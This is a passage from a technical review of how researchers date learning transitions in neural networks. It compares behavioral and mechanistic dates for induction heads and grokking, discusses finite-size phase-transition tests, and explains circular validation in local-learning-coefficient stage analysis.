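The ablations strengthen the evidence for this connection in small models. Olsson and colleagues found that, from the start of the window to the end of training, removing induction heads from small attention-only transformers eliminated almost all in-context learning. In these models, the heads appear and the network starts to depend on them at the same time, as far as the checkpoints can show. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, and they caution that some other change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the better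 use of context.

Aoyama and colleagues compare the signals more directly. They feed a model 50 random tokens twice and record four quantities during the second copy:

- **Prefix matching:** the average attention that a head pays to the correct earlier token.
- **Logit attribution:** how much the head's output favors the correct next token, which corresponds to copying.
- **Recall accuracy:** how often the whole model ranks the correct token first.
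- **Mean rank:** the average position of the correct token in the model's ranking of all tokens.

All four measures change abruptly at about the same time in the plotted example, a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights. Recall accuracy rises slightly later than the other three. Part of this delay comes from the metric, because accuracy doesn't improve until the correct answer is ranked first. Like accuracy, mean rank measures the whole model's behavior, but it changes along with the attention pattern.

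Aoyama and colleagues report prefix matching in their main results and date formation by the start of its rise. They also found that a formula predicts this date from the batch size B and the context length C, the number of tokens in each training sequence. The number of updates before formation is about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

and it doesn't depend on the size of the model. The predicted and observed dates, expressed in tokens, have a correlation of .986.

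For the example model, with B = 16 and C = 128, the formula gives about 10,200 updates, or 21 million tokens. Checkpoints at that stage were 10 million tokens apart, or nearly 4,900 updates, which is too coarse to convert "slightly later" into a precise number of steps.

The formula also allows a rough comparison with Howe's behavioral date for the public Pythia models. Pythia trains on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula predicts formation after 390 updates, or about 0.8 billion tokens. Howe's criterion, a 2-nat advantage on repeated text, puts the change between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, which is 0.25 to 1.3 billion tokens later. Some of this gap must come from the dating rules, because the formula predicts the start of a rise, while Howe's criterion marks when a fixed level is crossed.

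Metrics can even differ on whether induction heads formed. Aoyama and colleagues trained some models on artificial text in which each token was independent of the one before, apart from repetitions they added. Prefix matching never indicated induction heads in these models, but other metrics showed partial induction-like behavior when repetition was frequent.

### Abilities that are present but not shown

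A network may have an ability that an ordinary test doesn't reveal. Park, Okawa and Lee (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied this in generative models trained on synthetic data. They describe a model's progress as a path through "concept space", where each axis represents one independent property of the data. For example, if the properties were color and size, a model that learned color first would move along the color axis before turning toward size.

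Park and colleagues found that such paths sometimes turn suddenly. At these turns, they could make the model manipulate a concept by intervening on its internal representations, although ordinary prompts could not yet do so. Dating the ability by intervention therefore gives an earlier date than dating it by prompting. A successful intervention is good evidence that the ability is there, but a failed one may only mean that the researchers tried the wrong intervention, so the intervention date is best read as the latest time by which the ability was present. Park and colleagues used toy datasets, and they hypothesize that the result extends to generative models in general.

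The delay could arise because the last part of a network doesn't yet make good use of what the earlier parts have learned. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, examined this possibility in grokking. They split each network into an encoder, which turns an input into an internal representation, and a readout, the final layer, which turns that representation into an answer.

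To measure the encoder, they group the representations by correct answer and project them onto random subspaces of decreasing dimension. The critical dimension is the smallest dimension at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower critical dimension means the groups are more robustly separated.

Chou and colleagues tracked this number in networks that learned to do modular addition, combine reorderings, or tell whether a few selected inputs contain an even or odd number of negative values. It fell gradually, and part of the fall always came before test accuracy began its late rise. That part was 20% to 80% of the total fall when the number was measured on training examples, and 5% to 50% when it was measured on test examples.

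Their results count against the idea that the encoder stays idle until grokking begins. The test figures matter more for generalization, though, and at the low end, 95% of the improvement comes after accuracy has started to rise. How much of the ability was hidden beforehand depends heavily on the task and architecture.

The readout contributed to the delay. Before grokking, its updates favored the training examples over the test examples, and this bias faded as test accuracy rose. The bias was much smaller in comparison networks that generalized without a delay.

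Chou and colleagues also found a case of delayed generalization in which the representation got worse first. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 of the 60,000 available images, starting from unusually large weights. While its test accuracy was still low, its critical dimension rose and a new readout fitted to the same representation became less accurate. With standard initial weights and the full training set, neither the delay nor these signs appeared. A late rise in accuracy can therefore follow either hidden progress or a decline in the representation.

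### The measured gaps side by side

The table collects these cases. A blank cell means the study did not measure that date or gap. The transformers in the first three rows crossed 95% at step 11,914 on average.

| Case | Behavioral date | Mechanistic date | Which comes first | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, transformer (Mehendale and Chopra) | 95% test accuracy | Restricted loss halfway down | Mechanism | 1,966 steps |
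| Same transformers | 95% test accuracy | Start of fall in effective rank | Mechanism | 1,888 steps |
| Same transformers | 95% test accuracy | Steepest fall in effective rank | Behavior | 905 steps |
| Modular addition, one hidden layer (Mehendale and Chopra) | 95% test accuracy, step 12,633 | Effective rank 1% below its maximum, step 19,000 | Behavior | 6,367 steps |
| Grammar in BERT (Chen and colleagues) | Capabilities onset | Structure onset | Mechanism | Shorter than the steep loss drop |
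| Exposed and unexposed phrases (Muckatira and colleagues) | 80% accuracy on unexposed pairs | | | |
| Induction heads (Olsson and colleagues) | Rise in in-context learning, 2.5–5 billion tokens | Prefix matching, same window | Not resolved | |
| Induction heads (Aoyama and colleagues) | Rise in recall accuracy | Rise in prefix matching | Mechanism, slightly | |
| Concepts in generative models (Park and colleagues) | Ordinary prompts work | Internal interventions work | Mechanism | |
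| Encoder and readout in grokking (Chou and colleagues) | Start of late rise in test accuracy | Gradual fall in critical dimension | Mechanism, in part | |

### Why neither order is a law

Internal structure often comes first because behavior depends on it, as when a network needs an induction head before it can use one. But this fixes the order only for behavior that needs that structure. BERT with its syntactic attention suppressed still scored 67% on BLiMP, so it must have made some grammatical judgments by other means. A researcher who used the appearance of syntactic attention to date when a model learned grammar would find no date for such a model, even though it had learned some grammar.

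Behavior doesn't depend on the changes that tend to come last. The one-hidden-layer networks all generalized, but compression came late under the standard settings, came early with the added penalty, and barely occurred with stronger weight decay. Because the training procedure can move such a change before or after generalization, its date is a poor substitute for a behavioral date, even if the order is consistent within one experiment.

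Many of the gaps are also short compared with how long the changes themselves take. In the transformers, the midpoints of restricted loss and test accuracy are about 900 steps apart, but accuracy takes more than 1,000 steps just to go from 50% to 95%. The circuit reaches its midpoint first, but the circuit and test accuracy are both improving for much of the transition.

We also cannot convert one date into another by adding the average gap. In the transformers, the steepest fall in rank follows the 95% crossing by an average of 905 steps, with a standard deviation of 506, so a converted date would typically be off by a few hundred steps. In the one-hidden-layer networks, the standard deviation of the gap is 3,248 steps, although the 95% crossing varies by only about 300. Knowing when one of those networks generalized barely helps us predict when it will start to compress.

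## Is there a single true date?

The dates for a single run can differ by hundreds or thousands of steps, and there are three possible explanations. There may be one hidden event that every criterion measures with some error. There may be several real events, each with its own date, such as a circuit forming, the output coming to depend on it, and the old solution disappearing. Or the change may be gradual, so that any date is a convention.

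These views imply different things about the gaps between dates. If there is one event, the gaps should shrink as measurement improves. If there are several, an intervention should be able to move one date without moving another. If dates are conventions, the gaps should persist even as measurement improves, and the curves should have no natural boundary.

### One event, measured with error

Mehendale and Chopra's transformers fit the one-event view well. Across 29 runs, the step at which test accuracy reached 95% had a correlation of .99 with the step at which effective rank fell most steeply. If one run generalized 1,000 steps later than another, its effective rank also fell most steeply about 1,000 steps later. The average lag between the two dates could then be a constant bias. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports a similar agreement between two measures of a network's internal geometry,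 which collapse together near the rise in accuracy.

But two separate events would be just as closely correlated if one triggered the other after a fairly constant delay. A better test is to improve a measurement and see whether the gap shrinks. The experiment in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) allows this test. Sivasankar trained 60 transformers to multiply modulo 59, 97 or 113, averaged each hidden unit's activation over all inputs with the same answer, and measured how many units followed the same wave as the answer changed.

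Whether a unit seems to follow a wave depends on how the answers are ordered. Modulo 7, the natural order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, while successive powers of 3 give 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. In the order of powers, multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their positions, so the activations of a network organized around multiplication form clean waves in that order but look scrambled in the natural one.

The table shows when the measure first reached a fixed level, relative to when the network reached 95% accuracy on unseen examples. The averages leave out the few networks where a reading never reached the fixed level.

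| Prime | Order of powers | Natural order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2,850 steps before | 105 steps after | 645 steps after |
| 97 | 1,745 steps before | 789 steps after | 1,029 steps after |
| 113 | 890 steps before | 1,511 steps after | 1,832 steps after |

Reading the activations in the wrong order delays the structural date by roughly 2,400 to 3,000 steps, and that part of the disagreement is measurement error. Correcting the order shrinks the gap between the structural and behavioral dates for 113, but more than doubles it for 97 and widens it from 105 steps to 2,850 for 59. Networks that organized early were only slightly more likely to generalize early, with a rank correlation of .18 pooled across Sivasankar's tasks. Noise in either date would weaken that correlation, so it is not decisive, but it is far below the .99 in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers.

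### Several events, moved separately

Mehendale and Chopra also report the clearest case of changing one date alone. They took three one-hidden-layer networks at step 20,000, when test accuracy was already 100%, and continued training to step 100,000 with different values of ε, a small constant in the optimizer AdamW. Late in training, when gradients are tiny, ε determines the effective learning rate. Effective rank fell from 115.1 to 104.8 with the usual ε and to 94.7 with a smaller one, but rose to 117.8 with a larger one. The networks had generalized thousands of steps earlier, so the late drop in effective rank cannot be a delayed measurement of generalization.

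Truong shifted the timing of compression relative to generalization by adding layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal vectors to a standard size. At the grokking step, the embedding's compression was 87% complete without layer normalization and 25% complete with it. The experiment used few random seeds, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its size.

In another experiment, Truong fixed the total size of the weights at different levels. Networks with larger weights generalized later, with rank correlations of .90 for multiplication and .85 for addition. The correlations between weight size and the date of compression were only .18 and .29. An earlier analysis of four or five levels per task had given .40 and .95, but after adding more levels, Truong abandoned the idea that the same mechanism determines both dates. Seven and nine levels are still too few to show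 that the date of compression doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

Someone who thinks there is a single event could argue that effective rank is a bad indicator of it and discard that criterion. This is reasonable for the one-hidden-layer networks, whose outputs depend on nearly all directions even after training. But anyone who does this needs a reason to keep the other criteria besides the fact that those criteria agree with each other.

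*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies spectral entropy, which falls before a network generalizes. Spectral entropy is high when the network's internal vectors spread evenly over many directions and low when they concentrate in a few. In ten transformer runs, it fell below 0.609 an average of 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. When the researchers mixed the internal vectors to keep the entropy high, this delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps. The delay was about 8,300 steps when they also kept the size of the weights on its normal course.

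These delays suggest that the fall in entropy helps cause generalization, although mixing the vectors may also slow learning in other ways. But in simpler networks without attention, the entropy fell and the network never generalized, so the fall is hard to describe as an early measurement of generalization.

The gap can also vary with the task. *ILDR* (2026) groups internal vectors by answer and compares the distances between groups with the distances inside each group. This signal came 400 steps before generalization for modular addition and multiplication, but 2,900 steps before for division. A date based on the size of the weights came 700 steps after generalization on all three tasks. The constant 700-step delay could be a biased reading of one event, but a lead that changes with the task is harder to explain that way. *ILDR* suggests that the network learns the structure for division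 before its output layer can use it, but adds that this needs confirmation.

Researchers who describe the transition as several events disagree about their order. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a sequence in modular addition that begins at the output. The final layer reaches the right arrangement of answers, then the embeddings align with it, and only then is perfect generalization possible. The two accounts may both be right, since the networks differ, but neither gives a standard sequence of dates for a new network.

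### Events that take time

Even when the events are separated, the date of an event can depend on the threshold chosen to define it. Truong counts the embedding as compressed when its rank has completed 90% of its fall after the grokking step. By that rule, the time from generalization to compression is about equal to the time from the start of training to generalization. Requiring 80% of the fall lowers the ratio of the first time to the second to 0.65, and requiring 95% raises it to 1.46. We could not determine the right percentage by saving checkpoints more often.

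Physicists have the same problem with changes of state. A true phase transition, in which some quantity jumps or has a kink, is possible only in the limit of infinite size. In a finite system, the standard quantities come from a sum over finitely many states, and the total varies smoothly with temperature because each term does. A glass of water has so many molecules that the difference between it and an infinite system doesn't matter in practice. Some changes stay smooth even in an infinite system, and physicists call these crossovers.

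Whether water has a single transition temperature depends on the pressure. Below a critical pressure of about 22 megapascals, it boils at a definite temperature, where its density changes most steeply and its heat capacity peaks. Above that pressure, dense water still turns into thin vapor over a narrow range of temperatures, but the steepest density change and the heat capacity peak occur at different temperatures. Aoki, Fodor and colleagues (2006), in *The QCD transition temperature*, use this example to explain their results on quark matter, the state in which protons and neutrons dissolve into quarks and gluons. They simulated the change on increasingly fine grids and located it with three quantities. Temperatures are in MeV, a unit of energy, and 151 MeV is about 1.75 trillion degrees.

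| Quantity | What it describes | Transition temperature | Width of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiral susceptibility | Response to a change in the mass of the light quarks | 151 MeV | 28 MeV |
| Strange quark number susceptibility | Fluctuations in the number of strange quarks | 175 MeV | 42 MeV |
| Polyakov loop | Energy needed to pull a quark and an antiquark apart | 176 MeV | 38 MeV |

The gap of about 24 MeV remains after extrapolation to an infinitely fine grid, with an uncertainty of 4 MeV. Aoki and colleagues conclude that there is no unique transition temperature.

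Aoki and colleagues treat their disagreement with another group differently. Both groups used the chiral susceptibility, but the other group got 192 MeV and Aoki and colleagues got 151. The same quantity should give the same temperature, so one result had to be wrong. Aoki and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the other group's coarse grids and about 9 MeV to a slightly different definition of the susceptibility. The same distinction applies to training dates. If two laboratories apply the same rule to the same run and get different dates, at least one has made an error, but different rules can give different dates without any error.

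### Does grokking become sharp in the limit?

Experiments can test whether grokking approaches a true transition as the system grows or remains a crossover. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* tests this on modular addition with a fixed architecture. In the comparison with physics, the modulus p corresponds to system size, and the fraction f of all pairs that are in the training set corresponds to temperature.

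For each combination of p and f, the researchers trained 50 transformers for up to 40,000 steps. They then measured how strongly the internal vectors concentrate in a few directions:

m = ln(variance in the top five directions / variance in all other directions)

They averaged m over the last 40 measurements of each run, so it describes the late, settled network. From the 50 values they computed a version of the Binder cumulant, a standard tool in physics:

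U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets denote averages over the 50 runs. Doubling every m leaves U unchanged, so U depends on the shape of the distribution and not on its scale. In a simple magnet, m is the magnetization, which can be positive or negative. In the disordered state, its values form a bell curve around zero and U is near 0. Deep in the ordered state, U approaches 2/3, as *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) explains.

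The test is to plot U against temperature for several sizes. At a continuous transition, where m changes without a jump, the shape of the distribution hardly depends on size, so the curves cross near the critical temperature. Each pair of curves crosses at a slightly different point, and *1/9 Magnetization Plateau in a Classical Kagome Ising Ferromagnet* (2026) gives the rule by which these points converge as size grows. If there is no common crossing, the change may be a crossover, according to *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026). At a first-order transition, such as boiling, two states coexist, the distribution has two peaks, and U dips to a minimum.

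For grokking, the curves for 13 primes from 53 to 251 crossed near a fraction of f = 0.39. In a second experiment, with six primes from 149 to 397 and more closely spaced fractions, the crossing was near 0.418 and the spread between pairs fell from 0.057 to 0.019. The variation between runs peaked near the boundary, and the peak kept growing with the prime p. A power law, which grows without limit, fitted these peaks much better than a curve that levels off, with a difference of 16.8 in AIC, a score for comparing fits. Assuming one peak for each of the six primes, the leveling curve's squared error was about 16 times the power law's.

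This is good evidence against one simple kind of crossover. But the leveling curve in the comparison bends downward from the start, so it would also fit badly if the peaks grew quickly at first and leveled off beyond p = 397. The study states that it does not test every possible crossover. It still goes much further than *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, which infers a transition from a single model without varying any size.

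The study could not determine whether the transition is continuous or first-order. In the first experiment, the minimum of U extrapolated to almost exactly zero, which suggests a continuous transition. In the second, the two largest primes had negative minima and the extrapolated value was −0.67, which suggests a first-order one. But the 50 runs formed one cluster rather than the two expected from a first-order transition.

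A few unusual runs can make U negative without forming a second state. For example, if 48 runs end at m = 1 and two end at m = 5, U is −1.25. Larger primes might settle the question, but the network's width is fixed at 128, so at some point the network may be too small for the task, and the experiment would then be measuring that limit instead.

### What a sharp limit would say about one run

Even if later work confirms it, the boundary is in the amount of data and doesn't identify a training step. It also isn't a general minimum for grokking, since Mehendale and Chopra's transformers generalized after training on 30% of the pairs. No run in the study lasted more than 40,000 steps, so the networks that hadn't reorganized by the end might have done so with more training.

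Testing for a sharp limit in training time would require a different experiment. Zhao recommends naming the quantity and the sequence of models before claiming that an ability emerges. Here, researchers would increase p, date each transition by several criteria, and check whether the gaps between those dates shrink relative to the time before the transition. If they do, the criteria converge on one event as p grows, and their disagreement in small systems is a finite-size effect.

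Even then, the limit would not determine a single step in a finite run. In the scaling law that Zhao describes, the width of a transition shrinks as a power of size. If the width is inversely proportional to size, a transition that takes 2,000 steps at p = 100 would take 200 at p = 1,000. That result does not determine whether the transition at p = 100 should be dated to the beginning, middle or end of its 2,000 steps.

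A transition can also become sharp relative to the whole run without taking fewer steps, as happens in the deep linear network when the starting weights are made smaller. Two criteria for dating the transition could then differ by the same number of steps whatever the size of the starting weights.

The several-events and convention views are compatible, and together they fit modular arithmetic better than the one-event view does. Forming a structure, using it and discarding the old solution are distinguishable changes, but each happens over many training steps. Someone who needs a single date has to choose which change to date and which point within that change to use.

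### Choosing by purpose

One proposal is to choose the date according to its purpose. A warning about a new capability needs a behavioral date, and probably an early one, because a model that succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten already deserves a warning. An explanation of how the capability arose needs a mechanistic date. Calibrating an instrument requires an analytic date, because the true curve is known and any remaining timing error comes from the instrument. Physicists make similar choices. Aoki and colleagues note that quark number susceptibilities are useful for heavy-ion experiments because they can be related to fluctuations from one collision to the next.

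One objection is that researchers could choose whichever purpose makes their detector look best. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, an alarm 1,000 steps before the 95% crossing gives early warning of generalization, but it is almost 1,000 steps late if the purpose is to find the midpoint of restricted loss. A researcher who sees both numbers before choosing a purpose can describe the detector as an early-warning system and leave out the delay.

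Researchers can fix the purpose, and the dating rule that follows from it, before they see the results. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) does part of this in a check on 12 grokking runs. The researchers chose how to smooth the signals before looking at the event times, and report lead times for several signals and several fractions of the change. Sivasankar fixed the threshold, random seeds and training budgets before the main experiments and labeled later analyses as exploratory.

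A rule fixed in advance can still be a poor one. Sivasankar's threshold favored the order of powers, because even untrained networks scored higher in that order. A later check required each reading to rise by the same amount above its untrained level, and the order of powers still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime. Researchers may also know from pilot runs which date will suit their detector. If they also report the lead against the other dates as a secondary result, readers can see how much the lead depends on the choice of date.

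## What goes wrong when the signal that sets the date is also being tested?

Fixing the dating rule in advance stops researchers from picking whichever date suits their detector, but it doesn't help if the rule uses the same signal as the detector. Suppose someone dates transitions by the steepest fall in effective rank, then tests a detector that raises an alarm at the steepest fall in effective rank. The timing error is zero in every run, even if nothing else about the network changed at that step.

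This is the simplest form of circular validation, which means scoring a detector against a reference date that depends on the same signal or on ingredients the two share. Other forms are harder to spot:

- The detector and the reference are different measures, but researchers compute both from the same test examples or the same Fourier components.
- Researchers draw the boundaries between stages by eye, with the detector's curve in view.
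- Researchers set the boundaries with the detector and only then look for other metrics that change at about the same time.

### How much error the overlap hides

Suppose, for this calculation, that a transition has a true date T. The detector puts it at T + d and the reference puts it at T + r, where d and r are their errors. The detector's apparent error is the difference, d − r. T cancels out, so it does no harm if both signals respond to the same real change. Errors they share are harmful because they also cancel out, so the comparison doesn't reveal them.

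If d and r have standard deviations σ_d and σ_r and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the apparent error is

√(σ_d² + σ_r² − 2ρσ_dσ_r)

Every detector in the table is equally good, with a true error of 500 steps. Every signal used in a reference also has an error of 500 steps.

| How the detector relates to the reference | Apparent error in steps |
|---|---|
| It is the reference | 0 |
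| Its error correlates at 0.8 with that of a single-signal reference | 316 |
| It is one of three independent detectors averaged into the reference | 408 |
| It is independent of those three | 577 |
| It is independent of a single-signal reference | 707 |

Averaging three detectors makes a better reference, with an error of about 289 steps. But each detector pulls the average toward its own date, so it seems more accurate than an equally good detector outside the average. This advantage is large enough to change a ranking, since an included detector with a true error of 866 steps would get the same score as an outside one with a true error of 500.

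The correlated case is worse because the correlated detector would score better than a perfect one. Against a single-signal reference with an error of 500 steps, a perfect detector would appear to be off by 500 steps, since all of the reference's error would be counted as the detector's. The correlated detector appears to be off by 316.

A lag common to all the signals doesn't show up in any of these figures. Suppose every signal is a trailing average over the last 2,000 steps, which delays a steady rise by about 1,000 steps. The detectors and the reference would all be late by that amount, so their dates would match. A new detector with no delay would then seem to give about 1,000 steps of early warning. More training runs would make the estimate of this false lead more precise but wouldn't remove it.

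Other fields have names for these mistakes. In medicine, incorporation bias arises when researchers judge a diagnostic test by how often it agrees with a final diagnosis that was based partly on the test's result. In neuroscience, double dipping means using the same data to select something and to measure it. If researchers record pure noise at 1,000 points in the brain and pick the ten strongest readings, those ten will average about 2.7 standard deviations above zero, although new recordings from the same points would average about zero. Looking for metrics that change near a boundary and then citing the ones that do is a similar form of selection.

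### Different measures with the same ingredients

Nanda and colleagues compute restricted and excluded loss from the same list of key frequencies. If the list omits a frequency that the network uses, restricted loss falls too late because part of the circuit is missing from the test, and excluded loss rises too late because that part still lowers the loss. Both dates would be late, so agreement between them would not reveal the mistake.

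*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) uses similar measures. In a transformer that learns addition modulo 197, a loop becomes more prominent in the learned representations as the network generalizes. The paper also computes accuracy with only the dominant Fourier frequencies and accuracy without them, and reports that both closely track test accuracy. Late in the run, the dominant frequencies carry nearly the whole answer, so removing everything else changes little. Accuracy with only those frequencies then has to agree with test accuracy, so only the earlier part of its curve can provide new information.

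The loop and the frequencies are also related, since both describe numbers arranged on a circle. If a network forms the circle before it can use the circle to answer, a detector based on the loop and a date based on the frequencies could both be too early, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

The two signals can sometimes share a test set without harm. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) follows a ratio that indicates how well the training points of each class cover the validation points (examples held back from training) of the same class. For a network that learns addition modulo 37, the paper marks where the ratio starts to rise beside the rise in validation accuracy. There are only 1,369 possible pairs, so if the validation set contains every pair outside the training set, it can't be an unusually easy sample of those pairs. But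 100 questions drawn from a much larger set could happen to be unusually easy, which could make both signals rise early.

Besides using the same examples, the ratio and validation accuracy both depend on whether the network treats a validation point like others with the same answer. We should expect them to rise at about the same time, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ratio gives a separate warning.

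*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* uses separate data for the detector and the reference date. The detector uses the log-probability that the network assigns to the right answer on 100 fixed training examples, while the reference date comes from test accuracy. An odd choice of training examples can make the detector early or late, but it cannot shift the reference date in the same direction. Both signals still come from the same network, because otherwise the detector could not register the change.

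### How the local learning coefficient sets its own dates

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the most fully documented case of a detector that supplies its own reference. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used it to divide training into stages in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They present it as an alternative to progress measures that doesn't require understanding the network's mechanism first.

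The LLC measures how much freedom the weights have to move without raising the loss. To estimate it at a checkpoint with weights w*, Hoogland and colleagues do the following:

1. Start a random walk at w*. Each step follows the gradient toward lower loss on a small batch of data, adds random noise and pulls the weights back toward w*.
2. Average the loss along the walk, and average again over several walks.
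3. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by a constant.

In symbols, the estimate is

λ̂(w*) = nβ [average loss on the walk − loss at w*]

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the walk avoids high loss. For the language model, nβ is about 22, so if the walk raises the loss by an average of 2 nats, the estimate is about 43.

The LLC measures more than the steepness of the loss surface. If the loss is a·w² for a single weight w, an ideal walk gives an LLC of 1/2 for any positive a, because the walk stays closer to the bottom of a steeper valley and the average rise in loss is the same. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum in a way that changing a can't reproduce, and it gives 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss gives zero. A low LLC therefore means the loss surface is highly degenerate, and researchers often read it as a sign of a simpler solution.

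Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. The walk might therefore find lower losses nearby and move away from w*. Hoogland and colleagues prevent this with a strong enough pull toward w*, and they get stable estimates throughout training, but they describe why this works as an open problem.

### From a curve to stage boundaries

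Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve, calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and place a boundary wherever the slope is zero. They also accept points where the slope reaches a local minimum close enough to zero, because some plateaus are not perfectly flat.

The idea comes from an analogy with the Bayesian transitions described earlier. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief pauses between them.

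The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for near-plateaus, and whether time is logarithmic. Switching to log time cannot move a true peak or trough on a given curve, because the slope against log t is t times the slope against t, and both are zero at the same point. It can move or remove a near-plateau. Once someone has fixed these settings, the procedure needs no further human judgment. *Stagewise development in neural networks*, the researchers' summary of the work, accordingly says that such probes "automatically discover" stages.

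They applied the procedure to two transformers. One is a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. The other has about 50,000 weights. It is given pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule and has to predict the output for a new input. It can do this well only by inferring the rule from the examples in its context, which is a form of in-context learning. For each model, the LLC curve gave four boundaries and therefore five stages.

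After setting the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes in structure and behavior that coincided with the stages.

| Stage | Steps | Changes they found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predictions come to match how often one token follows another |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | The model starts using token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Two heads attend more to the previous token |
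| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | None |
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | The model learns the best prediction that ignores the context |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | It learns to use the examples in the context |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in the final normalization layer fall to zero |
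| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | Both changes continue, and the loss of weights spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | From 320,000 | None |

LM marks the stages of the language model and LR those of the linear regression model. Eight of the ten stages have a match.

### What the matches are worth

The count of eight is weaker evidence than it looks, because the stages cover the whole run and a change at any step must fall inside one of them. Seven unrelated changes scattered at random over five equally likely stages would land in about four of the five on average, and the language model has matches for four.

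Changes that line up with the edges of a stage are better evidence. Deleting the language model's information about token positions barely changes its loss until about step 900, the boundary between LM1 and LM2, and then begins to raise it. Around that boundary, the model's predictions also come closest to the statistics of token pairs. The LLC calculation has no term for token positions or token pairs, so this agreement is not built into the method.

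Other boundaries have less support. Attention to the previous token rises through both LM3 and LM4, so it doesn't mark the boundary at step 8,500. The rise of the induction heads during LM4 does give some reason to separate the two stages, though the heads that later make up the induction circuit start working together as early as LM2. In the regression model, the normalization weights fall to zero on both sides of step 126,000, and LR4 differs mainly in how far the loss of weights has spread.

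Hoogland and colleagues can fairly reply that the structural and behavioral metrics are separate evidence that the stages are meaningful. Their test for induction heads measures attention on artificial sequences of random tokens, which the LLC estimate never uses. There is some overlap elsewhere, because the language model's validation set is the first 100,000 of the million lines they set aside for the LLC estimates. The score for in-context learning is averaged over a validation set of that size, so it should hardly matter which lines were sampled.

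This defense supports the claim that the stages are meaningful but doesn't show how accurate the LLC's dates are. LM4 lasts 8,500 steps, so a rise in induction heads counts as a match whether it starts at step 9,000 or step 15,000. To measure a timing error, someone would have to date the rise from its own curve and compare that date with the stage boundary. Hoogland and colleagues mention only one mismatch, in which the regression model completes its context-free prediction "slightly after" the end of LR1, and they don't express the gap as a timing error.

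The boundaries also mark pauses between changes. A detector that fires halfway through LM4, at step 12,750, might mark the exact midpoint of induction-head formation, but it would be scored as 4,250 steps late against the boundary at step 8,500.

Repeating the experiment gives only partial reassurance. Hoogland and colleagues trained five copies of each model from different random starting weights. The first four language-model stages appeared in all five runs, as did all five regression stages, with very little variation. In three of the language-model runs, the last stage split into further stages, but they draw no conclusion from this because late LLC estimates are noisy. The consistency shows that the boundaries are not accidents of one run, but a bias shared by every run would produce the same consistency.

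### Other measures scored against the LLC

Hoogland and colleagues also make a circular comparison between the LLC and rival measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. These measures describe how sharply the loss curves. In the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues find that the Hessian measures miss three of the four stage boundaries. But they used the LLC to define the boundaries, so it could not have missed any.

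The comparison would come out differently if turning points in the curvature of the loss defined the stages. The curvature starts to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC is still rising, so the LLC would miss that boundary. The curvature turns upward again at about step 120,000, close to the LLC boundary at 126,000.

The result is still some evidence against the Hessian measures. Two of the LLC boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, are also clearly visible in the ordinary loss curve. The Hessian measures show only one boundary in total, so they must miss at least one of these two. This evidence doesn't rely on the LLC, but it is much weaker than a score of one out of four against the LLC's four.

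Later researchers who reuse stage boundaries can also inherit the assumptions behind them. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of two-layer language model and uses stages LM1 to LM5 as the background for its plots. The paper's refined LLC either lets only part of the network move during the random walk, such as a single attention head, or measures the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code.

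In one experiment, Wang and colleagues measured the refined LLC of each head on text generated by a one-layer model. Early in training, these curves stayed close to those for ordinary text, then began to diverge around LM3. Wang and colleagues had expected this because a two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model around that stage. The behavioral comparison is separate evidence for the timing. The divergence of the refined curves is much weaker evidence for the LM3 boundary, since that boundary came from the same kind of estimate on the same kind of model.

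In an idealized network whose loss is the sum of two terms, each depending on its own group of weights, the LLC of the whole network is the sum of the two groups' LLCs. A sharp turn in one group's LLC therefore produces a turn in the total. Real attention heads interact, so their refined LLCs don't simply add up, but we still expect the total and its parts to change together often.

Wang and colleagues check their measure against other evidence. They sorted the heads into types by what each one attends to and what goes wrong without it. A clustering algorithm that grouped the heads by the shape of their refined LLC curves recovered the same types. They also overwrote the signal passing from one group of heads to a head that matches brackets, and found that the effect on nested brackets changed at the point in training they had predicted. The clustering result supports the claim that heads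 with different jobs develop differently. The second experiment comes closer to testing timing, because it measures a change in how heads interact without using the LLC.

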